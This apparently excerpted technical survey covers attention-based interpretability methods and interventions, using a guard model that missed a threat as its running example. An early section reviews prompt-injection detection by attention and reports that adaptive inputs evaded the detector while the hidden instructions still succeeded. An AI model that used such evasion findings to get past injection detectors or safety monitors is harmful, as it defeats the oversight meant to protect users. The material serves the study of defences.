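$$\mu_N - 4\sigma_N > \mu_A + 4\sigma_A$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that sum on normal inputs ($N$) and attacked inputs ($A$). In Llama-3-8B only about 0.3% of the heads passed. The average of the sum over these heads is the focus score, and the detector flags an input when the score falls below a threshold.

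On two datasets and five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker had an AUROC between 0.97 and 1.00. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. On one of the datasets, the detector scored 0.986 for Llama-3-8B with the selected heads and 0.821 with all of them, so an average over the whole model, like the engineer's, would have been a much less reliable detector.

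Hung and colleagues also use the distraction effect to explain why models follow hidden instructions. Their evidence is that the types of attack that succeeded more often drew more attention away from the user's instruction. They did not test whether cutting or boosting the attention of the selected heads changed what the model did. The detection scores cannot show this either, because they concern whether a document contains a hidden instruction, not whether the model obeyed it. A model that read the instruction and ignored it might show the same shift. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports a similar pattern in jailbreaks, where attention moved towards the text around a harmful request equally whether or not the model complied.

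Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the alarm on AI agents, which call tools such as a banking service and act on what the tools return. Attackers can hide instructions in the returned text. When Kawasaki and Lee selected heads the way Hung and colleagues had, the average AUROC over the same five models was 0.97 on one of the original datasets but 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. Selecting the heads using AgentDojo examples raised the AgentDojo average only to 0.62.

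A linear classifier that Kawasaki and Lee trained on the focus scores of all heads still reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on AgentDojo. In Qwen2-1.5B, the one model they examined more closely, about 42% of heads gave a larger share of their attention to the user's instruction when the tool output contained an attack, the opposite of distraction. Hung and colleagues' selection rule discards all such heads. These heads hardly mattered on the dataset where the original alarm did well. The exact share is unreliable, because the AgentDojo sample had only 51 examples and about a quarter of the heads did not keep a stable direction when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the training data. But attention patterns still predicted attacks in a setting where distraction no longer described them.

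The new classifier needs training examples from the setting where it will run. When trained on any of the other three datasets, it scored between 0.62 and 0.65 on AgentDojo. Attention still transferred better than the model's internal activations. Averaged over all pairs of different training and test datasets, the AUROC was 0.79 for the new classifier, 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.58 for a classifier trained on last-layer activations.

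Long documents also cause problems. Hung and colleagues found that document length had little effect on the focus score, but *AttnTrace* (2025), which presents a method for tracing an output back to the passages responsible, reports that the best threshold for Attention Tracker changes with length. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in long documents, finds that existing detectors in general struggle to tell these instructions from harmless text.

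*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports the most damaging result for distraction as an explanation. Inputs adapted to evade Attention Tracker raised its miss rate to 66% on one benchmark and 100% on another, and every input it missed still made the model do what the attacker wanted. An attack can therefore succeed without a low focus score. Distraction could still be part of how ordinary attacks work, since the adapted inputs may work through a different mechanism.

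The engineer could not copy this alarm directly. Attention Tracker measures attention to the user's instruction, whose position the operator knows. The engineer could compute the 0.5% of attention on the threat only after someone had found the threat. An alarm for missed threats would have to use something available beforehand, such as attention to the guard model's own instructions or each head's overall attention pattern.

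### When a predictive head is not a helpful one

Overall attention patterns can predict errors to some extent. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) studied three models that complete Java code. They treated each attention pattern as an image, encoded it with a vision model and grouped each head's patterns into clusters. They then used a classifier to predict from the clusters alone whether a completion was correct. Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The classifier was 55% to 70% accurate, depending on the task, and did best when the task was to predict where lines end.

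Katzy and colleagues switched off heads that predicted errors by setting their outputs to zero, on 1,000 completions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. In the best case, switching off a few of the heads that mattered most to the classifier gave a net gain of 271 correct completions, or 13.6 percentage points. Switching off a few hundred made every correct completion wrong and corrected none of the others. Switching off randomly chosen heads caused only a gradual decline, so the classifier had found heads with an unusually strong effect on the output.

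It had not shown what that effect was. Accuracy rose when Katzy and colleagues switched off a few heads whose patterns indicated an error, but also when they switched off a few whose patterns indicated a correct answer. They suggest that removing heads settles a competition between several circuits that can do the same task, and say that this needs more research. The gain would probably also be smaller in normal use, because when a model is usually right, switching off heads can fix fewer errors and spoil more correct answers.

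Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, show the same split between prediction and cause in much smaller models. They trained 270 tiny transformers to judge strings of brackets. A model could label all the training data correctly either by checking that a string had as many closing brackets as opening ones or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. Li and colleagues then tested the models on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested, to see which rule each model had learned.

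Attention patterns on ordinary strings often predicted whether a model would label test strings by the nesting rule. Some heads distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point, which is a sign of bad nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to label most of the test strings by the nesting rule. Of all the models in this group that did so, 68% had such a head.

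Li and colleagues then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. In models where a head consistently attended to the badly nested positions, accuracy on the nesting rule fell, as expected if the head helped apply it. Accuracy rose in models with another type of head, which attended to those positions only when the whole string had too many closing brackets. The presence of this second type predicted just as well that a model followed the nesting rule, even though these heads lowered its accuracy on that rule. Switching off heads one at a time gave the same result. Li and colleagues think the second type may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

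They don't regard this as a failure, because they think predicting what a model will do on new inputs is worthwhile in itself. They also think an attention pattern can reliably indicate that the model is applying a rule, even if the pattern plays no part in applying it. An alarm is enough for a company that only wants to know which "safe" verdicts a person should check, provided the company keeps testing it on the kinds of document it receives. An engineer who wants to repair the guard model needs more than an alarm, which can narrow 1,152 heads down to a few worth testing but can't show which of them to change. Boosting a head because its pattern accompanies correct verdicts could make the model miss more threats.

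## The case for replacing raw weights with attention flow and attribution

Raw attention weights don't show which words the information at a position came from, how much of it a head copies, or which label it makes more likely. Since 2020, researchers have proposed measures to fill these gaps. Some use only the attention weights, combined across layers, and others trace the output back through almost the whole model. Most still give every input token a score, so the engineer with the missed threat could colour a heatmap with those scores instead of raw weights.

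### Following attention through the layers

When an early head copies the gist of a threat to a full stop, a heatmap can highlight the full stop. To address this problem, *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the original words.

The first is attention rollout, which treats each weight as the share of information that passes from one position to another. Let $W_l$ be the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, with one row for each token being updated. The residual stream also carries each token's own vector forward, so rollout adds the identity matrix $I$ and halves the sum to keep each row adding up to 1. It then multiplies the layers together, starting from $\tilde{A}_1 = A_1$:

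$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}$$

The multiplication adds up all the paths from a word to a later position, and each path counts as the product of its weights.

Take a two-layer guard model that reads "kill", a full stop and "verdict", the decision token. In the first layer, the full stop gives 0.9 of its attention to "kill" and 0.1 to itself. The decision token gives 0.1 to "kill", 0.1 to the full stop and 0.8 to itself. In the second layer, the decision token gives 0.1 to "kill", 0.8 to the full stop and 0.1 to itself. Averaging with the identity matrix gives

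$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.45&0.55&0\\0.05&0.05&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

for the first layer and (0.05, 0.4, 0.55) for the decision token's row in the second. The rollout score of "kill" is therefore

$$0.05\times 1 + 0.4\times 0.45 + 0.55\times 0.05 = 0.2575,$$

and 0.18 of that comes through the full stop.

The second method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow between the decision token and each word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The three paths to "kill" carry 0.05, 0.4 and 0.05, so its flow score is 0.5. Each word gets its own calculation, so the scores do not add up to 1.

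| Token | Raw weight in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| kill | 0.10 | 0.258 | 0.50 |
| full stop | 0.80 | 0.248 | 0.45 |
| verdict | 0.10 | 0.495 | 0.55 |

The raw weights make the full stop look eight times as important as "kill", while rollout and flow both put "kill" slightly ahead.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the measures on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, ranked the words by how far this lowered the probability of the correct answer, and compared that ranking with each attention ranking. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. However, raw weights from the first layer reached 0.69, probably because the vectors there still mostly represent single words. The gains nearly disappeared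 in DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model that they tested on the sentiment of film reviews. Its correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Rollout also assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally at every layer. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much of each token's representation comes from other positions and found the share considerably below half. Rollout therefore tends to overstate how much information tokens take from each other.

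Attention rollout and attention flow also overstate the importance of early tokens in models that generate text, a problem that matters for guard models in particular. Abnar and Zuidema worked with models in which every token can attend to every other. In a model that generates text, tokens attend only backwards, so more paths lead to the early ones. In the engineer's file, the opening of the meeting notes would look more important than it was. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) rescales the flow scores so that all tokens score the same when all the attention weights are equal.

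The other problem is computing time, which Abnar and Zuidema estimate grows with $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. For 20,000 tokens and 36 layers, flow would take about 14 billion times as many steps as rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments on much shorter inputs because it was too slow.

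### Is attention flow a fair division of credit?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, gave a theoretical reason to prefer flow. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. To explain a model, researchers treat the tokens as players and some property of the prediction as the payoff. If $v(S)$ is the payoff that a group $S$ earns, player $i$ receives

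$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\big]$$

where $R$ runs over all orders in which the $n$ players could join, and $P_i^R$ is the group that joined before $i$. Each player thus gets the average of what it adds.

Suppose a document contains two threats, and either is enough for the label "unsafe". Deleting only one leaves the label unchanged, so each has a leave-one-out score of zero. Each has a Shapley value of one half, because only the first threat added changes the label, and each comes first in half of the possible orders. Under Shapley values, a token that never changes the payoff always gets zero, and two tokens that always add the same amount get the same credit.

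Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that raw attention weights can't be Shapley values unless all tokens receive equal attention. Shapley values add up to the whole payoff, so the payoff would have to be the total attention. Each attending token's weights sum to 1, so it always adds exactly 1 to this total, and its Shapley value would have to be 1. In practice, tokens receive unequal attention. They say a similar argument rules out attention rollout. They claim that attention flow does give Shapley values if the players are all tokens in one layer and the payoff is the total flow through them. Tokens in the same layer have no connections to each other, so blocking one should not affect the flow through the rest.

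Metzger and colleagues dispute this last step, because tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity later in the network. For example, two tokens might each be able to send 0.5 to a third position that can pass on only 0.5. Together they deliver no more than either would alone, so what one adds depends on whether the other is present. The fair credit is 0.25 each, but an algorithm that finds the maximum flow might send all of it through one of them.

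Metzger and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating a separate flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. This makes the flows Shapley values, but Metzger and colleagues call this "trivial". The same definition would turn any list of scores into Shapley values, including the decision token's raw weights, so being Shapley values is no reason to prefer flow. In both versions the payoff is an amount of attention, but the engineer wants to divide up the guard model's score for "unsafe".

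### Counting what a head copies

Rollout and flow still ignore the value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the length of what a head actually adds for each token. In the notation used for the toy guard model, the norm-weighted score is

$$\lVert a_{ti}\,W_O v_i\rVert = a_{ti}\,\lVert W_O v_i\rVert$$

A token with an attention weight of 0.9 and a transformed value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, more than twice as much, even though a heatmap of the weights would show it as one-ninth as strong.

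In BERT, such reversals are common for certain tokens, including the separator, where Brunner and colleagues found misleading attention peaks. Kobayashi and colleagues analysed 992 Wikipedia passages and found that the separator's value vectors tended to be shorter where its weights were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. In this respect, the separator resembles the default token that Elhage and colleagues described. BERT also gives frequent words shorter vectors, but not consistently lower weights. For ordinary words, the correction is smaller. Within a typical head, vector lengths vary by about 22% around their average, and the correlation between weight and length is close to zero.

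A vector's length does not show how it affects the output. One long vector could push the output towards "safe" and another towards "unsafe", or two could cancel out, and norm-weighting would mark all of them as important. Norm-weighting also covers only the attention layer, not the MLP that follows it.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) extends the measurement to a whole layer with a method called value zeroing. To measure how much token $i$ takes from token $j$, it sets the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head but keeps all the attention weights. It then runs the rest of the layer, including the MLP, and compares the new vector at position $i$ with the original:

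$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\, \tilde{x}_i\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the layer's normal output at position $i$, and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is its output with the value vector of token $j$ set to zero. Value zeroing leaves the layer's attention weights unchanged, whereas deleting the token from the input would also change the queries and keys and so redistribute attention among the remaining tokens.

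The paper tested value zeroing on sentences in which a single word determines the right answer, such as a plural noun that requires "these" instead of "this". Raw weights in BERT highlighted this word less than random scores did, while value zeroing picked it out better than the other attention-based measures across all layers. The paper also combined each measure across layers by rollout and correlated the result with the effect of blanking out each word. The correlation was 0.26 for value zeroing, 0.19 for norm-weighting and −0.10 for raw weights. After fine-tuning, the correlation for value zeroing rose to 0.31.

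These correlations are low even for the best method, and the one for raw weights is far below the 0.71 that Abnar and Zuidema found for rollout on a similar task in their small model. Including more of the layer did not always help. Extending norm-weighting to the residual stream and the rescaling steps, but not the MLP, lowered its correlation from 0.19 to −0.08.

### Measuring the push towards a label

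None of these measures depends on the label. A heatmap for "safe" would look the same as one for "unsafe", because it shows where information went and ignores what the model did with it at the end. Gradient-weighted attention adds this by multiplying each weight by the gradient of an output score $y$ with respect to that weight:

$$a_{ti}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{ti}}$$

In the toy guard model with "lunch", "kill" and "verdict", let $y$ be the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe". The gradient of $y$ is −0.3 for "lunch", 5 for "kill" and −0.2 for "verdict". Multiplying each gradient by its attention weight gives attributions of −0.200, 0.450 and −0.049. A negative attribution means the text pushes the model towards "safe".

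The toy model is linear, so these numbers are exact. In a real model, a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. The method in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* combines gradients with a second kind of score, called relevance, across all layers, and removes negative contributions at each one. The engineer could use such a method to see which text supported "safe", but not which text counted against it.

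Relevance comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer, working backwards. In a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of output $j$, and $x_i W_{ij}$ is the amount input $i$ adds to that output. If a threat adds 3 to the score for "unsafe" and the meeting notes subtract 1, the score of 2 is divided into 3 for the threat and −1 for the notes. Early versions for transformers applied these rules only inside the attention blocks and passed no relevance through the MLPs, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

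Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies two things that both depend on the input, the weights and the value vectors. An earlier method, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give half to the values and half to the weights. They then pass the second half back through the softmax to the scores $s_i$ that produced the weights:

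$$R_{s_i} = s_i\Big(R_{a_i} - a_i\sum_j R_{a_j}\Big)$$

From there it continues to the queries and keys, so a phrase can get credit for directing attention to itself or elsewhere, as well as for the content that heads copied from it.

To test the scores, Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from the input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. With a good ranking, the model loses confidence quickly in the first test and slowly in the second, so they measured the area between the two curves. On Wikipedia text with LLaMA 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85 and a random ranking −0.07. Rollout scored −3.49, much worse than random, perhaps partly because it is biased towards early tokens in models of this kind. AttnLRP needs about as much computation as a gradient, while deleting each token of the engineer's file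 in turn would take 20,000 runs.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a flaw in AttnLRP's equal split. Suppose two models each multiply the inputs 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. The first model multiplies 2 by 3 and then multiplies the result by 4, so 4 receives half the relevance and the scores are 6, 6 and 12. The second multiplies 3 by 4 first, so the scores are 12, 6 and 6. AttnLRP gives the inputs different scores in the two models, even though both compute the same function and setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both.

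You et al. also compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores in BERT. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On long reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. They blame the softmax rule, which approximates the effect of small changes and can misjudge the effect of removing a token entirely. Treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers.

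Agreement with leave-one-out may not be the right goal. When You and colleagues removed tokens in order, as Achtibat and colleagues had done, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on short reviews and slightly worse on long ones. Leave-one-out scored less than half as well as either method on the long reviews, perhaps because it assigns almost no importance to words that repeat each other. The best method therefore depends on the test, and nobody has shown which test best matches the question about a missed threat.

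### Why a head attended where it did

Token scores don't show the steps between the input and the label. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs, which are meant to map these steps for a single prompt. The method first trains a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of many units called features, most of which are inactive at any time. Each feature tends to respond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a type of phrase. The method then runs the prompt with the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model, and adds correction terms for the replacement's errors.

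Holding the attention patterns fixed makes the calculation manageable, because attention then adds up vectors with constant weights. The direct effect of one feature on another is its activation multiplied by a fixed number. The graph connects input words, features and possible outputs by these effects, and pruning removes the weak connections. In a guard model, such a graph might show a "violent threat" feature at the full stop supporting the label "unsafe", while features for office routine support "safe".

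But a graph of this kind treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it can show what the heads moved but not why they attended to the meeting notes instead of the threat. Ameisen and colleagues list this as a limitation. For example, when a model repeats a name from earlier in a text, the graph can trace the name to its earlier mention without showing why the head attended to it. CP-LRP has the same limitation because it also treats the attention weights as constants.

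Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this later that year in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. If the residual stream at each position is roughly a sum of feature vectors, a head's query-key score for two tokens splits into contributions from pairs of features:

$$q_t\cdot k_i \approx \sum_m\sum_n (W_Q f_m)\cdot(W_K g_n)$$

Here $f_m$ are the feature vectors at the attending token, $g_n$ are those at the token it may attend to, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. A large term might pair a "check for danger" feature at the decision token with a "violent threat" feature at the full stop. If that term were missing in the long document but present in a short one, the engineer would have a specific fault to investigate.

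If the term were still there, the cause might be the rest of the document, because the softmax makes each token's attention depend on every other token's score. A token whose score is 5 higher than every other token's gets 60% of a head's attention among 100 tokens, but only 0.7% among 20,000. Tracing the threat's own score would show no difference between the short document and the long one.

### Testing the replacements

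A measure can rank tokens correctly by the size of their effect and still be wrong about whether they raise or lower the model's confidence. Raw attention weights were often wrong in this way when Liu and colleagues removed the highest-scoring input. They also ran this faithfulness violation test on the proposed replacements. Some of these give negative scores, so the test also counts a violation when removing a negatively scored input makes the model less confident.

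The table gives the average violation rates for two transformers that answer questions about images. It also gives the scores Achtibat and colleagues obtained by removing tokens from Wikipedia text in LLaMA 2 (higher is better). The two columns come from different models and tasks.

| Measure | Wrong sign | Token removal, LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 47% | −0.07 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 45% | not tested |
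| Rollout | 43% | −3.49 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 42% | not tested |
| Input × gradient | 50% | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 42% | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | 21% | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | not tested | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | not tested | 10.93 |

Rollout and norm-weighting barely improve on random scores in the first column. They correct which tokens count and how much but, like raw weights, never give a negative score. The gradient makes the largest difference. In smaller classifiers of customer reviews, it cut the violation rate from 31% to 2%. Using only the gradient's sign gave 16% and using only its size gave 15%, so both matter. But multiplying the input by its gradient did slightly worse than random in the transformers, which complicates Bastings and Filippova's advice to use saliency methods instead of attention.

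Liu and colleagues also found that the usual faithfulness scores hardly differ between groups of explanations with few violations and groups with many. Those scores average over many tokens, so a wrong sign on the most important token can go unnoticed.

All of these tests remove part of the input, and the result can change with the method of removal. Liu and colleagues averaged over three methods. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested two methods separately: deleting tokens and replacing them with text from other examples. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, removed the rest, and measured how much of the model's original prediction survived. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same size and recorded the explanation's win rate, which is how often its tokens preserved more of the prediction than a random set did. A win rate of 50% is no better than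 chance.

They tested gradients, and attention averaged over all heads and layers, on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Deletion and replacement disagreed most about attention in Llama 3.2, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement, which is worse than random. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the two rates were nearly equal, at 77.3% and 77.5%.

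For attention, the median gap between the deletion and replacement results was 1.7 percentage points across the 21 combinations of model and short-text task. Basu and Chakraborty say that the choice of method moved the results by 8 to 44 points, but that range describes the larger gaps. Deletion tended to give higher win rates on short texts, while replacement did so for most models on long film reviews. For Llama 3.2, attention won 71.3% of comparisons on these reviews with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. The deletion figure may be lower because removing four-fifths of a long review leaves something very unlike normal text.

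In 18 of the 56 English settings with deletion, the explanation did worse than random choices. Of these, 14 used gradients and 4 used attention, and some of the 18 results were so close to 50% that they may be noise. In one film review described as "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient in Llama 3.1 picked out the word "a" and did worse than every random set. Averaged attention is cruder than any of the replacements, but on short texts it mostly did better than gradients. Basu and Chakraborty did not test rollout, gradient-weighted attention or AttnLRP, so these results don't show whether the more complete measures would have done better.

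Attention's win rate also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 43% to 73% across five versions of the instructions given to GPT-2 for short film reviews. When three models judged whether one sentence follows from another, the win rates had almost no correlation with how well the highlighted words matched those that people had marked as important. So a heatmap that highlights the threat is not more likely to be faithful just because a person would have highlighted it too.

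The engineer can reduce the risk of being misled by removing the threat in more than one way and comparing the effects with those of removing random passages of the same length. Testing only the top 20% of tokens would be too coarse, because that is 4,000 tokens in a 20,000-token file. A ranking could do better than random sets of that size even if it put all 60 tokens of the threat near the bottom of the 4,000.

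## The case that only interventions explain, and what interventions can get wrong

Deleting or replacing the threat shows how much it affected the guard model's output, but not whether low attention to it caused the wrong label. Interventionists hold that testing a causal claim about one part of a model requires changing that part and letting the rest of the model respond. Kadem and Zheng, who defend this view, point out that an attention map describes what a model did, while removing an attention head tests what it would have done without that head.

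Neural networks suit such experiments unusually well. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, note that researchers know a network's causal structure down to every parameter and can read or change any value inside it. They write an intervention as do($Z = z'$), which fixes an internal quantity $Z$ at the value $z'$ and lets everything after it run as usual. Its total effect on an output $Y$, for an input $u$, is

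$$TE = Y(u \mid do(Z = z')) - Y(u)$$

The engineer can run the same 20,000 tokens twice, with and without the intervention, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. If $Z$ is the attention on the threat and $Y$ is the score for "unsafe", the total effect is how much $Y$ would change for this one file if $Z$ were set to $z'$. The hard parts are choosing $z'$ and interpreting the result.

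### What each intervention changes

Ablation replaces everything that a head adds to the residual stream. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over a set of reference texts, and resample ablation with the head's output on some other text. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score for "unsafe" on the engineer's file, 2 on average over the reference texts, and 0.5 on a memo. Zero ablation removes 3 points, mean ablation removes 1, and resampling from the memo removes 2.5. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025), a study of heads that support mathematical reasoning, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. All three kinds of ablation test whether the head's output is necessary.

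Attention knockout keeps the head but blocks chosen routes between tokens. It sets the score between two tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that attention weight zero and redistributes it among the other tokens. In the toy guard model with "lunch", "kill" and "verdict", knocking out "kill" removes its contribution of 0.450 to the push towards "unsafe". The weight on "lunch" rises from 0.665 to 0.731 and the weight on "verdict" from 0.245 to 0.269, so the push towards "safe" grows from 0.249 to 0.273. Knockout tests whether a route is necessary. If it blocks only the route from the threat to the decision token, information about the threat can still reach the decision token through another token, such as a full stop, so a complete test has to block attention to the threat from every later token.

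Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. It needs two similar inputs that the model handles differently, such as a file whose threat the guard model catches and one whose threat it misses. Copying a head's output from the successful run into the failing one tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the answer "unsafe". Copying in the other direction tests whether the head's normal output is necessary for that answer. Researchers often report how much of the gap between the two runs' scores a patch closes. If the score for "unsafe" is 4 in the successful run, −1 in the failing run and 1.5 after patching, the patch has closed half of the gap.

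The two inputs have to line up token by token. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) patched activations from undamaged prompts into damaged versions. In pretrained models, they could do this only for kinds of damage that kept the tokens aligned. The engineer would therefore need two equally long files with the threat in the same place. The result also depends on which position is patched. In a ten-layer model that continues number sequences, patching a damaged position in the first layer had about 20 times the effect of patching an undamaged one. A few layers later, patching the undamaged positions had the larger effect. Patching only the threat's own tokens in a late layer could likewise have no effect, because other tokens already hold the information.

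Boosting raises the attention on chosen tokens. Multiplying a weight $a$ by $k$ and rescaling all the weights to add up to 1 gives

$$a' = \frac{ka}{1 + (k-1)a}$$

so a 16-fold boost would raise the threat's 0.5% to 7.4%. Sharpening multiplies all of a head's scores by a constant, which moves attention towards the tokens that already scored highest. In the toy model, doubling the scores lowers the weight on "kill" from 0.090 to 0.016. Boosting and sharpening test whether a different attention pattern is sufficient to correct the label. If boosting works, low attention still might not be the original fault, because a stronger signal could also make up for later layers that respond too weakly to threats.

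| Intervention | What it changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, mean or resample ablation | The head's whole output | Necessity |
| Attention knockout | The attention pattern | Necessity |
| Patching from a failing run into a successful one | Output, pattern or value vectors | Necessity |
| Patching from a successful run into a failing one | Output, pattern or value vectors | Sufficiency |
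| Boosting or sharpening attention | The attention pattern | Sufficiency |
| Scaling up a head | The head's whole output | Sufficiency |

Suppose that ablating a head makes a guard model miss threats. The head's output was necessary, but its attention pattern might be identical on threats and harmless text, with the value vectors accounting for the entire difference in output. For the same reason, ablating a supposed refusal head can't show that a shift in its attention switches refusal off. To test the pattern alone, researchers have to change the attention weights while keeping the value vectors fixed, as Li and colleagues did when they forced heads to spread their attention evenly. Even then, the value vectors in later layers change because those layers receive different inputs.

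### Two focused heads, one of which matters

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an ablation that distinguished two heads that looked equally focused. TabPFN is a transformer that predicts values in tables. The version studied has 18 layers, each with three heads that move information between columns. In one experiment, the model had to predict $y = a \cdot b + c$ from columns holding $a$, $b$ and $c$. Gupta and colleagues measured each head's focus by the entropy of its attention, scaled so that 0 means all the attention is in one place and 1 means it is evenly spread.

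In the first layer, heads 0 and 2 both scored 0.22. Ablating head 2 there had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times that of ablating either other head in any layer. Ablating head 0 in the first layer had almost no effect. Focused attention is therefore not enough to make a head necessary.

Gupta and colleagues did not compare which columns the two heads focused on, so the result doesn't show whether it matters where a head attends. They also measured each head separately, so another head may have compensated for head 0.

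Patching gave different results for the same model. Gupta and colleagues corrupted the input, then restored one head's output at a time. The best result was similar for each of the three heads. Restoring head 2 helped most in the seventh layer, although ablating it did the most damage in the first. On a second task, with 50 input columns, restoring the original output of head 1 or head 2 in some late layers moved the prediction further from its original value. The original and corrupted runs had probably diverged too far by those layers for their activations to be compatible.

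### Redundant heads

Suppose heads A and B both copy the threat to the decision token, and each adds 3 to a signal for "unsafe". A later MLP passes on at most 3, and the rest of the file subtracts 1. The label is "unsafe" if the result is above zero.

| Heads left running | Signal | Passed on | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 3 | 2 | unsafe |
| A only | 3 | 3 | 2 | unsafe |
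| B only | 3 | 3 | 2 | unsafe |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1 | safe |

Removing either head alone changes nothing, so an engineer who tests heads one at a time would dismiss both. But removing both flips the label, and restoring either one flips it back, so each head is sufficient but not necessary. Testing every pair among 1,152 heads would take 662,976 runs, and would still miss these heads if there were a third duplicate.

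Real models contain a lot of redundancy. Kadem and Zheng cite a 2019 study that removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. When Garg and Beck ablated all eight heads in a single layer of their number-sequence model, accuracy on damaged inputs stayed close to normal on average across layers.

The way researchers choose a group of heads to remove can also make each head look indispensable. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes 54 groups of heads whose removal pushed the probability of a target class above 0.5. In the 50 groups with more than one head, removing any one head alone was not enough. For 4,484 of the 4,600 heads, keeping that head while removing the rest of its group undid the effect. The paper attributes this largely to the search, which stopped adding heads as soon as the probability passed 0.5 and then pruned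 the group. Whether a head counts as necessary depends on which other heads are removed and where the researcher sets the threshold.

### Self-repair

Each duplicate head in the example behaves the same whether or not the other is present. In self-repair, by contrast, later components change their output after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. McGrath and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded how much every later layer added to the logit (the raw score before the final softmax) of the model's top answer. When they ablated middle layers, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from attention layers that contributed more than before, and the rest came from late MLPs that suppressed the top answer less than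 they normally do.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds to the correct token's logit without going through later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

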